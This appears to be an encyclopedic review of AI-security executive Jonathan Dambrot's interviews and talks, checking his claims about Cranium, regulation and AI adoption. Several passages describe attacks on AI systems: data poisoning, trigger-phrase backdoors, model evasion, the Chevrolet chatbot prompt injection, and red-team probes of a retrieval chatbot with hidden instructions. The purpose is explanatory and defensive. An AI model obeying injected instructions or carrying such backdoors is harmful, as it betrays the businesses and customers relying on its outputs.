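# Jonathan Dambrot's interviews, podcasts and conference talks on AI security

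## How Dambrot came to AI security from supplier risk

Jonathan Dambrot is co-founder and chief executive of Cranium AI, which sells software for finding, documenting and testing the AI systems a business uses. Since the company launched in April 2023, he has spoken regularly in public about AI security, by which he means protecting AI systems from attack and misuse. Others use the term to mean defending ordinary computer systems with AI, and Dambrot admits that the overlap causes confusion. He spent most of his earlier career on third-party risk, the danger a business takes on through its suppliers' systems and practices, and much of what he says about AI carries over from that work.

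### From Prevalent to Cranium

Dambrot says in Infinum's podcast episode *Navigating AI security and governance in 2024 with Jonathan Dambrot* that he started the third-party risk company Prevalent while studying for an MBA. Its customers wanted to know whether suppliers were looking after their data. Businesses usually checked by sending each supplier a long security questionnaire and reading the answers. RVAsec's *Speaker Feature Jonathan Dambrot*, a conference biography from his Prevalent years, says he chaired the SIG Committee at Shared Assessments, an industry group whose SIG is a standard supplier questionnaire.

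By 2016 his company was selling a faster way to check suppliers. Prevalent (2016) said that businesses often did this by hand and too slowly, and that its own platform had more than 200,000 suppliers on it. The company was announcing a $60 million funding round led by the investment firm Insight Venture Partners. Dambrot describes the same deal as the sale of the company, and Spring Mountain Capital, an earlier investor, called it an exit. These accounts are consistent if Insight bought out existing shareholders as well as putting in new money. Dambrot stayed on as chief executive until early 2019, when Prevalent (2019) announced his successor and kept him on the board.

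In 2018, his last full year at Prevalent, Dambrot co-hosted the company's podcast episode *Point-in-Time Assessments Are the Past, Continuous Monitoring Is the Future*, whose title summarizes his argument. A questionnaire describes a supplier on the day someone fills it in, and the supplier may change its systems the week after. He continued to make this argument at KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, where he led third-party security.

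Dambrot, Brand and Nash (2021) described the problem in *Enabling continuous risk visibility*, a set of slides for an audience at the US standards agency NIST. A client reviewed each supplier only every one to three years, at high cost, and assessed the supplier as a whole even when the client had bought one particular service. Dambrot, Brand and Nash proposed that the supplier's own systems send the client a steady feed of security data in a standard machine-readable format. One sample measure was the number of critical software fixes that a supplier had failed to install within seven days. KPMG had tried this with one large bank and one of the bank's suppliers, a lending platform, but the trial showed only that the data feed worked.

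Cranium's product later treated AI systems much as supplier-risk programs treat suppliers, by listing them, checking them and then monitoring them. KPMG's *Innovation leader in delivering trust and security to AI models* (2023) announced on 5 April that Cranium was becoming the first company to spin out of KPMG Studio, the firm's incubator. KPMG and the venture firm SYN Ventures provided seed money and took minority stakes, so KPMG's later praise for the company comes from a shareholder.

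### Who recorded him, and why

Dambrot's account of how Cranium began comes mainly from interviews he gave while he had a product to sell, to hosts who had their own reasons to be friendly. A host credited only as Brett interviewed him in the autumn of 2023 for *AI Security*, an episode of the podcast Category Visionaries. Its producer, Front Lines Media, charges company founders to make podcasts for them and advertises the service halfway through the episode. Infinum, the design agency behind the 2024 podcast Delivered, had run workshops and done design work for Cranium's product, as both the host and Dambrot mention on air. Neither host challenged a factual claim. The transcripts are therefore weak evidence about Dambrot's clients, though they are good evidence of what he thinks.

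The rest of the public record is a written interview, a session at the 2024 RSA Conference and scattered press quotations. RSA is a large trade event, and Cranium also launched a product feature there that year.

Several of the press quotations from Dambrot come from the same statement in the launch announcement. SiliconANGLE's *AI models security startup Cranium spun out of KPMG Studio* (2023) repeated his words with small changes. SecurityWeek's *KPMG Tackles AI Security With Cranium Spinout* took one sentence from the statement, though its reporter added that Dambrot hoped to find revenue in the coming rules on AI. In Dark Reading's *Fight AI With AI*, he made a new point, that data scientists do not understand the security risks of AI and security staff do not understand data science.

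### The idea of June 2021

Dambrot dates the idea for Cranium to June 2021. His KPMG practice had built 16 machine-learning models to help judge suppliers. He told Infinum that the team ran sensitive data from some of the world's largest companies through the models and deployed the models. Clients then made big decisions about their supply chains based on the output. He asked when anyone was going to secure all this, and his colleagues asked what he meant.

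Dambrot wrote a business plan and a pitch deck over a weekend. He says the deck was probably the worst anyone has ever seen. KPMG still gave him $3 million, on the understanding that the business would eventually leave the firm. He recruited design partners (customers who help shape an unfinished product) from his existing clients in finance, life sciences and consumer goods. He found that some of them could not say what AI meant inside their own organisation or which divisions were using it.

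He told Brett that over perhaps two years he had also spoken to "probably 100" chief information security officers (CISOs, the executives responsible for an organisation's security). He asked how they got a view of the AI systems in their organisations, and he never got a positive answer. The number is a rough estimate, and the CISOs were talking to someone who was developing a product to fill this gap. If they came from the same circle as his design partners, they mostly represented very large companies.

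All of this is Dambrot's own later account, and the 16 models and the $3 million come from a podcast about three years after the event. FOX Business' *AI unit Cranium spun out of KPMG as technology explodes* gives the date some outside support, reporting in April 2023 that KPMG's incubator had developed Cranium about two years earlier. But SiliconANGLE's *Cranium secures $25M in funding to enhance AI security and trust* (2023) put the founding in 2022, which may be when an idea became a formal project.

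His publications from the KPMG years fit this story less well. He co-wrote KPMG's *The extended enterprise* (2021) and wrote its foreword in April 2021. It presents machine learning only as a tool for noticing odd behaviour and combining data about suppliers, which is unsurprising two months before the idea. But a year after the idea, *How secure is your digital supply chain?* (Dambrot, 2022) still recommended AI as a tool. It urged security chiefs to bring in "AI-powered digital workers" to read suppliers' documents at high speed, and did not mention that these systems would need protecting too.

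Secrecy is a weak explanation, because although Cranium stayed out of sight until 2023, KPMG was selling AI security openly in 2022. KPMG's *AI security framework design* (2022), a sales flyer that lists Dambrot among the contacts, offered to map a client's AI systems and help defend them against attack. It cites an IBM study from May 2022, so it dates from about the time of his article or later. Dambrot probably covered only the benefits of AI because the article was about supply chains, though by then he had every reason to see the risks too.

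The flyer does support Dambrot on another point, that his group was working on AI security before it became fashionable. It doesn't mention ChatGPT or generative AI, the models that produce text, images or code and that came into wide business use from late 2022. Neither does KPMG's *Is my AI secure?*, an unsigned blog post from the same year as the flyer, which describes data and security teams each assuming that the other has the risk covered.

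Dambrot exaggerates when he says he could find nobody talking about it. The flyer quotes a Microsoft survey, dated March 2021, in which 89% of companies had no tools in place to secure their AI systems. KPMG left out the number of companies surveyed, so it is hard to know how reliable the percentage is. But somebody at Microsoft was asking Dambrot's question a few months before he did. The lack of interest he had found was among buyers.

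### Five hundred a year, fifty thousand a day

Dambrot's favourite example of why the models mattered is a client with tens of thousands of suppliers. The client could assess about 500 of them a year by hand. With the models, he told Infinum, 50,000 assessments a day became possible.

Suppose the client had 20,000 suppliers. At 500 assessments a year, it would take 40 years to assess them all. Even the three-year cycle that Dambrot thought too slow would require about 6,700 assessments a year, more than 13 times what the client could manage. At 50,000 assessments a day, the models could assess every supplier in just under ten hours if they ran around the clock. The client could then reassess every supplier daily, as continuous monitoring requires.

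These figures measure only speed, and Dambrot gives no error rate for the models. Estimating one would require comparing the models' results with careful manual reviews of the same suppliers, or with later breaches. A hypothetical example shows why the error rate matters. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 suppliers are dangerous, and the models catch 90% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would flag 180 dangerous suppliers and 990 harmless ones, and miss 20 dangerous ones. Following up all 1,170 by hand, at 500 a year, would still take more than two years, though that is much less work than reviewing all 20,000.

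The two numbers may also not count the same thing. KPMG's *Third-party security assessments* (2023) recommends that a business rate all its suppliers automatically and keep questionnaires for the riskiest, because questionnaires give "higher-fidelity details". KPMG's *Third-party security in the year 2030* (2024) describes software that could produce such ratings. It uses contract records, outside threat data and the supplier's financial health to estimate how likely a breach at the supplier is and how much it would hurt the client. Neither paper mentions Dambrot's 16 models. If his models worked in a similar way, though, the 50,000 were quick ratings and the 500 were full examinations, so the comparison overstates the models' advantage. A rough rating of every supplier may well be worth more than a close look at one in forty, but arguing that would require the error rates.

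### Ways to attack a model, and a parts list

Speed also gives an attacker more to gain, because a corrupted model can misjudge thousands of suppliers in a morning, while a careless reviewer misjudges one at a time. Dambrot told Brett that the security people he met lacked the vocabulary for this, and three of the terms he had in mind recur in nearly everything he says. The hypothetical attacks below illustrate each term using a model that rates suppliers.

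Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. For example, if a model learns from records of past breaches, an attacker who can edit those records could delete the breaches at a certain kind of badly run hosting company. The model would then learn to treat such companies as safe.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. For example, a model that rates suppliers might work normally until a document contains a particular odd phrase, then return "low risk" whatever else the document says. Ordinary tests will miss this because ordinary documents don't contain the phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Dambrot's work in supplier risk had prepared him for this problem, as KPMG was already warning in April 2021 of backdoors in commercial software that lie dormant until an attacker activates them. Investigators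 can hope to find the lines of code responsible for a software backdoor, but there may be no equivalent in a model because its behaviour is spread across a mass of numbers.

In model evasion, an attacker changes the input to a model without altering the model itself. The classic example is a spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through. A supplier could similarly rewrite its security policy in phrases that earn a good rating, without changing its actual security. According to KPMG, evasion differs from poisoning mainly in timing, because it happens after training, when the model is already making predictions.

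An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is a structured list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system, modeled on the software bill of materials that some companies already keep for ordinary programs. For the supplier-rating system, it would list the model and its version, the breach records used in training and where they came from, and each open-source library. If one of those libraries later turns out to contain malicious code, the owner can search its AI BOMs and see within minutes which systems to shut down or repair. Cranium's AI Card, as Dambrot described it to Brett, instead shows clients and regulators how well an AI system complies with rules and frameworks.

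A parts list doesn't detect any of the three attacks by itself. The poisoned breach records would appear on it under their proper name, like any other dataset. A business that buys its AI also has to rely on the supplier to fill in the list honestly and keep it current. Dambrot had spent years pointing out the same weakness in questionnaires.

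## What he argued in 2023, as generative AI spread

By the autumn of 2023 Dambrot had a four-part program for businesses that wanted to secure their AI. He explained it most fully to Brett in Category Visionaries' *Jonathan Dambrot, CEO and Founder at Cranium* (2023), released on 14 November. They probably recorded the episode in the second half of October, because Dambrot had just returned from a security summit, which KPMG's *Balancing ROI and Risk* (2023) dates to 11 and 12 October, and he expected a White House executive order on AI within about a month. President Biden signed one on 30 October.

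### The four-part program

The program starts with discovery, finding out what AI the organisation uses and what risks come with it. Dambrot put this first because CISOs had told him they lacked this information. Generative AI made their problem worse, since any employee could now start using it without involving a data scientist. He told VentureBeat that it was like the arrival of the iPhone, when people brought their own phones to work. He gave the example of an employee who photographs the company's data centre and uploads the pictures to ChatGPT for advice on redesigning it. The advice might be useful, but the company doesn't know where the pictures go or how the model's owner trains it.

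Cranium looked for AI through connectors, which are software links to platforms such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon SageMaker and Databricks. VentureBeat reported that Cranium could help with cases like the photographs. But developers use the platforms it listed to build and run models, and an employee's own ChatGPT account would not show up on them.

Once a business knows which AI systems it has, it should watch for attacks on them. In a statement published by SiliconANGLE (2023) in April, Dambrot said that AI needs new defences because models learn from new inputs, which makes new kinds of attack possible. This describes data poisoning well but fits model evasion badly, because most models that businesses use stay fixed between updates, and an attacker can fool a model even if it learns nothing from the attempt. Cranium also ran test attacks on its customers' systems and summarised the results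 as an AI Maturity Score out of 100. A single number is easy to show to a board, but two companies that score 70 may have quite different weaknesses.

Dambrot's next step was documenting compliance, because he expected regulations to hit over the following six months. He told Brett that within months, companies would be in trouble if they couldn't say where they used AI and whether it was secure and compliant. His prediction for regulation was too early, as even the EU AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024.

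The last part is examining suppliers' AI. Some businesses employ no data scientists and buy all their AI as a service, so their AI security is largely about supplier risk. In KPMG's *The leadership guide to securing AI* (2023), Dambrot added that many organisations are suppliers too and will have to answer their own clients' questions about AI. KPMG advised in the guide that organisations add questions about AI to supplier questionnaires until certificates or scores for AI became available. Dambrot distrusted questionnaires, but there were few alternatives in 2023.

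He said these four areas would deal with most of an organisation's AI security challenges. He gave no evidence for that, and Cranium sold products in the same four areas. The program is mostly about seeing and recording. It has no separate area for preventive work, such as restricting who can access the training data, which KPMG recommends in *Balancing ROI and Risk*. Cranium has since filled part of this gap. A sales sheet from Cranium (2026) lists the same four elements, plus a step in which the software applies fixes and checks that they worked.

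### How a company fills in an AI Card

Cranium launched the AI Card on 15 June 2023. In SiliconANGLE's *Cranium launches AI Card to streamline compliance and trustworthiness* (2023), Dambrot explained the launch by saying that ChatGPT had made organisations notice they didn't know where they or their vendors were using AI, or whether they could trust it.

To make a card, a customer connects an AI application to Cranium's assessment software. The software produces a file that covers the application's value, purpose, data and governance. The customer uploads evidence for each area, and the platform fills in any information it already has. It also maps the contents to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary US guidance from January 2023, and to the EU AI Act. The customer can then put the card on its website or send it to a client or a government agency.

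Suppose a bank makes a card for a model that screens loan applications. It might upload a record of where the training data came from, a test for bias and a policy that names the person responsible for the model. NIST's framework has four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The policy would count as evidence for "govern" and the bias test for "measure". Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the EU Act, so the bank would also have to show, for instance, that a human can oversee the model's decisions.

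A complete card shows that the bank has a document for each point, but the bias test could still be a poor one, and neither VentureBeat nor SiliconANGLE mentions an outside auditor. The EU half of the check was also provisional in 2023. The European Parliament had agreed its negotiating position on 14 June, the day before the launch, and the final text was still months away.

Customers can also use the card to check their suppliers. According to Cranium's *Company Recognized for Innovation in AI Regulation, Compliance, and Security Frameworks* (2023), a customer can set a security benchmark for each supplier and look for risks that many of them share. For example, if 30 suppliers depend on one model provider, a single failure there could affect all 30. Separate questionnaires would reveal the shared dependence only if somebody compared the answers.

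### What generative AI changed for Cranium

The biggest change was growing interest in AI security. Dambrot told Brett that people now wanted to talk to him about it, whereas two years earlier they mostly had not. He told VentureBeat that experimentation had "gone through the roof", and compared Cranium to the brakes on a race car, which let the driver go faster.

Generative AI also changed his plans for the product. Brett asked what advice he would give himself if he were starting again, and he said he would plan for more change. Cranium had based some early decisions on talks with its design partners, and it was now modifying them because the models had changed so much. In the previous six months to a year, it had built capabilities that "weren't really even in the conversation" two years before. He didn't name them, though the AI Card was evidently a response to ChatGPT, and he told VentureBeat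 that more tools for visibility into generative AI would follow early in 2024. Cranium (2023) announced on 1 November that it had hired Josh Harguess, who had been technical leader of the AI red team at the research organisation MITRE. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.) In his statement on the appointment, Dambrot mentioned the new challenges generative AI had brought for security teams.

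Dambrot named backdoors, poisoning and evasion to Brett, all attacks that researchers had studied for years before ChatGPT. He left out prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page. OWASP, a nonprofit whose lists of security risks many developers use, had ranked prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications in August 2023. Dambrot may have kept things simple because the podcast was for company founders, but this is a large omission from someone selling security for generative AI.

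### The practitioners' guide

Dambrot told Brett that no single organisation could solve these problems, and he pointed to *Balancing ROI and Risk* as an example of how a community might. The Global Resilience Federation, a nonprofit that helps industries share information about threats, set up a working group on AI security and asked KPMG to lead the discussions and write up the results. The contributors came from more than 20 organisations, including Microsoft, Johnson & Johnson, Wells Fargo and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Dambrot and three Cranium colleagues are listed among them. The chapters are unsigned, so the one on AI bills of materials is best attributed to the group.

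The guide gives independent support to one of Dambrot's main claims. It reports a consensus among security practitioners that they struggle to identify the AI in their own organisations. Dambrot was in the group, but so were security staff from several very large companies, who had no product to sell.

It also covers two attacks that he did not mention to Brett. In an inference attack, someone uses a model's answers to learn about its training data, such as whether it included a particular patient's record. In functional extraction, the attacker sends a model many questions and trains a copy on the answers, and can then experiment on the copy without anyone noticing.

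The chapter on AI bills of materials (AI BOMs) covers a finished model's training data, any pre-trained model it was built on and the vendors that supplied them. If one organisation trained a model and another trained it further, the AI BOM should record both steps. It should also note where the developers used anonymised data. The working group wanted organisations to request AI BOMs from their suppliers, and even to ask about those of web-based language models whose code is private. That would have been difficult in 2023. OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's training data when it released the model that March.

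Much of the chapter is about finding the AI an organisation uses, because nobody can write a parts list for a system they don't know about. The working group recommended a steering committee, ideally with the board's backing, to review and approve uses of AI. It also noted that some organisations had blocked ChatGPT partly to see which employees tried to open it. Such a block would catch Dambrot's employee with the photographs, at least on the company's own network. The chapter later covers technical controls, such as a filter between employees' prompts and the model. It doesn't specify a format for the parts list, so two suppliers could follow its guidance and produce documents that a computer couldn't compare.

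A contributor to Security Current complained that other writing on AI offered little to act on, and recommended an article by the federation's chief executive that covers the same topics as this advice.

### "Lumpy" regulation

Brett asked whether regulators might kill innovation, and Dambrot answered "Absolutely". He worried about "lumpy" regulation, with strict rules in some places and none in others. The EU had its AI Act, US states might each pass their own rules as they had on privacy, and India had said it would not regulate AI at all. A company building a new AI system would probably go wherever the rules were lightest. Brett added that big companies often welcome regulation because it pushes small ones out of the market. Dambrot agreed that this was a danger and said innovation would slow if only the largest companies were left to do it.

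Earlier in 2023, in a written interview with the website Unite.AI, he had also complained that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in October 2022, gave organisations too little guidance. Judging by both complaints, he seems to have wanted rules that were detailed enough to follow and roughly the same everywhere. Such rules would not obviously help Cranium, which sells software for keeping track of several sets of rules at once, so there is some reason to think he meant it.

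The argument about moving elsewhere is weaker than it sounds, because the EU AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the developer is based. A startup that moves to India escapes the Act only if it gives up its European customers.

He also wrongly told Brett that the EU had already approved the Act, which it did only in 2024. He may have been thinking of the Parliament's vote in June. The practitioners' guide, which has his name in it, correctly described the Act as still undergoing edits and formal voting. His guess that enforcement would begin in about 18 months was good, since the first bans applied from February 2025.

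Dambrot was half right about India. The government told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI, but by June a minister was saying that India would regulate AI to protect users from harm. Guidelines that the government issued in November 2025 still relied mainly on existing laws, so Dambrot's description proved more accurate than the ministers' changing statements would have suggested.

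US states did pass their own laws, as he had feared. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them only 72 hours to report such incidents. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

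These laws differ, but a developer could probably satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each rule. All three apply only to large developers. New York's duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts the small firms Dambrot was worried about, and none of the three laws covers a business that merely uses AI. A 2024 Colorado law came closer to what he feared because it covered businesses using AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

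### From 20% to 90% in six months

Dambrot also told Brett that AI had gone from "penetration rates of about 20%" to 80% or 90% in six months. He didn't say what the percentages measured, and survey results on AI use vary widely depending on who is counted. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really?* (2024) and the bureau's own *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) report the results. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the bureau's figures with a survey of executives. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* covers a series of surveys going back to 2017.

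| Source | Date | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, cited in KPMG's flyer | 2022 | Companies using AI | 35% |
| Census Bureau, in Fortune | Autumn 2023 | US firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% |
| Census Bureau, in Fortune | February 2024 | US firms using AI to produce goods or services | 5.4% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | December 2025 to May 2026 | US firms using AI in any business function | 17–20% |
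| Allen | November 2025 | US workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | 2017 | Respondents whose organisation uses AI | 20% |
| McKinsey | 2025 | Respondents whose organisation uses AI | 88% |

None of these surveys found a jump like the one Dambrot described. McKinsey's figures rose from 20% to almost 90%, but over eight years, and they had reached only 78% in 2024. The Census Bureau's figure rose by nearly half in a few months around the time he spoke, but by his numbers, adoption at least quadrupled.

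Dambrot worked with large companies, which probably explains some of the exaggeration, since the largest firms use AI most. As Allen points out, about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, and the Census Bureau counts each of them the same as a large bank. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of the total but employ 56% of the workers.

He may also have been counting experiments and plans, since he told VentureBeat that every technology product either had AI in it already or would within a year. Counting those makes 80% plausible, but it also makes the starting figure of 20% much too low. The IBM survey in KPMG's flyer had found another 42% of companies exploring AI in 2022, for a total of 77% before ChatGPT existed.

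### Three to five years

Brett ended by asking about the next three to five years. Dambrot said that companies that put off AI, or insisted it wasn't real, would lose ground to competitors, and that some business models would fail as a result. He was speaking in late 2023, so that period runs from late 2026 to late 2028 and has only just begun.

So far there is little sign of such failures. Census Bureau figures imply that about four in five operating US businesses were still not using AI in the spring of 2026, though many are small firms for which AI may not matter much. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, and nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI. Only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier. If most adopters can't see a benefit in their profits, their slower competitors are probably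 not yet in serious danger. However, McKinsey couldn't survey companies that had already closed, so this is weak evidence about failures.

Software companies may be the first to have the trouble he described. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A software company that loses sales this way is hurt by its customers' use of AI, even if it adopted AI as early as anyone, so moving quickly, as Dambrot advised, might not save it.

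His expectations for the technology have held up better. He mentioned Auto-GPT, a program from early 2023 that had a language model break a goal into steps and work through them, and said that such problem-solving would only improve. Auto-GPT was unreliable and often got stuck in loops. But by mid-2026, 40% of respondents to McKinsey's survey at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up their use of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools.

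## What he argued in 2024, at the RSA Conference and on podcasts

In May 2024 Dambrot spoke at the RSA Conference in San Francisco about AI governance, meaning an organisation's rules, roles and checks for deciding which AI it uses and how. He shared the session with Caitlin Fennessy, chief knowledge officer of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). According to the abstract in RSAC Conference's *AI Governance*, they would discuss how new governance and compliance demands were reaching security teams, what those teams should prepare for, where they should take the lead and whom they should work with. The abstract doesn't include answers, and only registered members can see the recording and slides. But Dambrot discussed much the same questions in July on Infinum's podcast Delivered.

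Cranium also launched a product, AI Exposure Management, on 6 May, the day the conference opened. According to CDO Magazine's *Cranium Introduces First-of-Its-Kind Exposure Management Solution for AI & GenAI* (2024), the software maps a customer's AI systems, compares them with known vulnerabilities and current threat reports, and helps the customer decide which threats to deal with first. In SiliconANGLE's *Cranium launches exposure management solution to safeguard AI systems* (2024), Dambrot explained the need for it by saying "No one knows if their AI is secure" and offered customers "peace of mind".

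The first statement is true if "knows" means having proof, but it remains true after a customer has bought the product. Testing can reveal weaknesses, but a clean result may only mean the testers missed some. Dambrot probably meant that few businesses had tested their AI at all. That claim is more plausible and a good reason to start testing, but it doesn't imply that testing will bring peace of mind.

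### Fear of AI and trust in it

Dambrot began the podcast by telling Infinum that he was "a bit of a utopian." He expected the world to be better in 50 years because technology had left most people far better off than they were 50 years ago. He expected AI to speed up this progress, and thought the planet's problems were big enough that we need it. His forecast only extends a past trend, and nobody can check it until 2074. His optimism was also conditional, because he said the disasters people worry about could happen if nobody manages the risks.

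He traced people's fear of AI to films such as The Terminator, in which the robots always end up killing us, but said that in practice "people fundamentally still trust AI systems more than we admit". A person can fear killer robots and still believe what an airline's chatbot says about refunds, so this isn't much of a paradox, though Infinum's *AI Security and Governance*, a write-up of the episode, calls it one. Dambrot's evidence for the trust was anecdotal. He mentioned drivers who followed their GPS into lakes, then told three stories that are easier to check.

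One story Dambrot told was about a robot that people followed during a fire. He got it from a book by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who works on AI red teaming at Microsoft. The original experiment took place at Georgia Tech. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

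While the volunteers sat in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had entered through. They all followed it, even if it had performed badly before. They began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

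Dambrot got the broad facts right, but he added that people followed the robot "to their death", when in most cases it was pointing to a real exit. The robot wasn't an AI system either, because a hidden researcher was steering it, though that matters less since the volunteers didn't know.

The bigger problem is his conclusion that people have an "innate trust" in technology. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure to people under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered, including that the volunteers were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. No group followed a human guide, so the experiment can't show whether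 people would have trusted a person less. Dambrot's comparison with GPS has better support, since Paul Robinette, who ran the study, made the same comparison in an interview with Computerworld New Zealand (2016).

Dambrot's next story was about a Chevrolet dealer whose chatbot "basically sold a car for a dollar", though no sale took place. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* records that in December 2023 a user instructed the dealer's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, then offered $1 for a 2024 Tahoe. The chatbot called it a legally binding deal. According to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*, the dealer removed the chatbot, and there is no sign that anyone got a car.

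The user was playing a trick and didn't trust the chatbot, so if anyone trusted it too much, it was the dealer. The trick was a simple form of prompt injection, in which the user types the instructions straight into the chat. That attack was missing from Dambrot's list in 2023. The dealer had bought the chatbot from another company, Fullpath, so this was also the kind of supplier problem Dambrot had worked on for most of his career, though he didn't describe it that way.

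The third story was that Air Canada's chatbot had "completely hallucinated" a refund policy and a judge had made the airline honour it. The ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and is not a court. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after a grandmother's death in November 2022. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel.

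Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called that "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found it liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, which included interest, fees and C$650.88 for the difference between the fares paid and the reduced ones.

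The chatbot may not have hallucinated. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place on 11 November 2022, nearly three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Many chatbots at the time gave answers that staff had written in advance. If this was one of them, a person made the mistake, and proofreading would probably have done more to prevent it than AI security. Rivers found that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably, because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is less accurate than another.

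So only the robot experiment shows people trusting a machine they had good reason to doubt. The other two stories are about companies that gave customers a chatbot without testing it enough. That point is narrower than Dambrot's, though probably more useful to a CISO, who can order more testing but can't do much about people's tendency to trust machines.

### Red teaming an AI system

Dambrot said that red teaming used to be more like penetration testing, in which testers do everything they can to break into a system and then write a report. An AI system has extra parts to test, including its data, its model and the endpoint that receives users' requests. How these parts fit together determines which attacks are worth trying. He also wanted testers to look for faults that can cause harm without an attacker.

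He gave retrieval-augmented generation, which Cranium uses in its product, as his example of an architecture that needs its own tests. When a user asks a question, the software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer based on those passages.

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot of this kind. A penetration tester might try to steal an employee's password or break into the server where the shop keeps its documents. A red team would also try things that need no break-in:

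- It might submit a complaint containing hidden instructions, in case the software later retrieves the complaint and the model obeys them.
- It might ask questions designed to bring up internal documents, such as the discounts that staff may offer to angry customers.
- It might add a false returns policy to the collection, to see whether anybody notices before the chatbot starts quoting it.
- It would ask ordinary questions about refunds and check the answers, which is how it could find a mistake like Air Canada's.

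The testers would have to ask each question many times, because a language model can answer the same question differently. If the chatbot gets the refund policy wrong once in 100 answers, a tester who asks once will almost certainly miss the problem. Asking 100 times gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, and reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts.

Red teaming is harder when a business rents its AI from a supplier. Dambrot described such systems as gray or black boxes, meaning that testers can see little or nothing of how they work. If the shop's model belongs to another company, the red team can only send it inputs and study what comes back. Dambrot said the work takes people who understand security, people who understand AI, and tools to bridge the gap between them. Cranium sells such tools, but red teams do need both kinds of expertise, because someone who knows only networks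 might not think of the complaint with hidden instructions, and a data scientist might not think of the stolen password.

He said Cranium's internal work followed a framework called "build, attack, defend". A yellow team builds the product, a red team attacks it and a blue team defends it, with AI helping all three. For the shop's chatbot, the yellow team would connect the model to the documents, the red team would submit the booby-trapped complaint, and the blue team would watch for similar complaints and block them. Security teams have long used red for attackers and blue for defenders. Including the builders makes sense because some weaknesses are easiest to remove in the design, for example by keeping the internal discount rules out of the document collection.

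At Cranium, the AI security, product and research teams all reported to Josh Harguess, a former MITRE red-team leader hired in 2023. Dambrot presented this as a way to move quickly. It also made the same person responsible for finding faults in the product and for releasing it, which a larger company might want to avoid.

### Who should govern AI, and in what order

When the host asked where a hypothetical bank should start, Dambrot said it should first agree on what it means by AI. Over the previous year and a half, he had held round tables with leaders from different organisations and found no consensus on this. He said the bank should then decide what it will and won't do with AI, write a policy and form a governance team, and choose tools only after that. He praised large companies for setting up groups that brought together AI leaders and security, compliance, legal and privacy staff.

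In 2023 his program had started with an inventory of a company's AI. Starting with a definition is better, because people who disagree about what counts as AI will draw up different inventories. The bank, for example, has to decide whether to include a fraud filter it has used for 15 years. If it does, its governance team may have several times as many systems to review. This order is less convenient for Cranium, which sells the tools that come last. But Dambrot said that large companies had spent the past year and a half on the early steps, so the next step for many of his listeners was to buy tools.

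Infinum's research found that 73% of companies were underprepared to bring AI tools into their operations. According to its write-up, Dambrot estimated that the true figure was closer to 90%. He also said that a CISO led AI governance in about half of large enterprises. In the rest, the job fell to some combination of the head of AI, someone like a CISO, and people from risk or privacy.

Neither number comes with any data. The second describes the companies Dambrot deals with, and a company is more likely to talk to a security vendor if its security chief is in charge of AI. Fennessy's association, whose members work in privacy, would probably meet more companies where a privacy officer is in charge. Dambrot's figure is therefore not enough to conclude that the job normally belongs to the CISO.

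Dambrot also predicted that within a year or two, people would be as familiar with AI threats such as data poisoning as they are with phishing. That was optimistic, because phishing emails reach almost everyone with an inbox, while few people train a model that an attacker could poison.

### Seven percent and four percent

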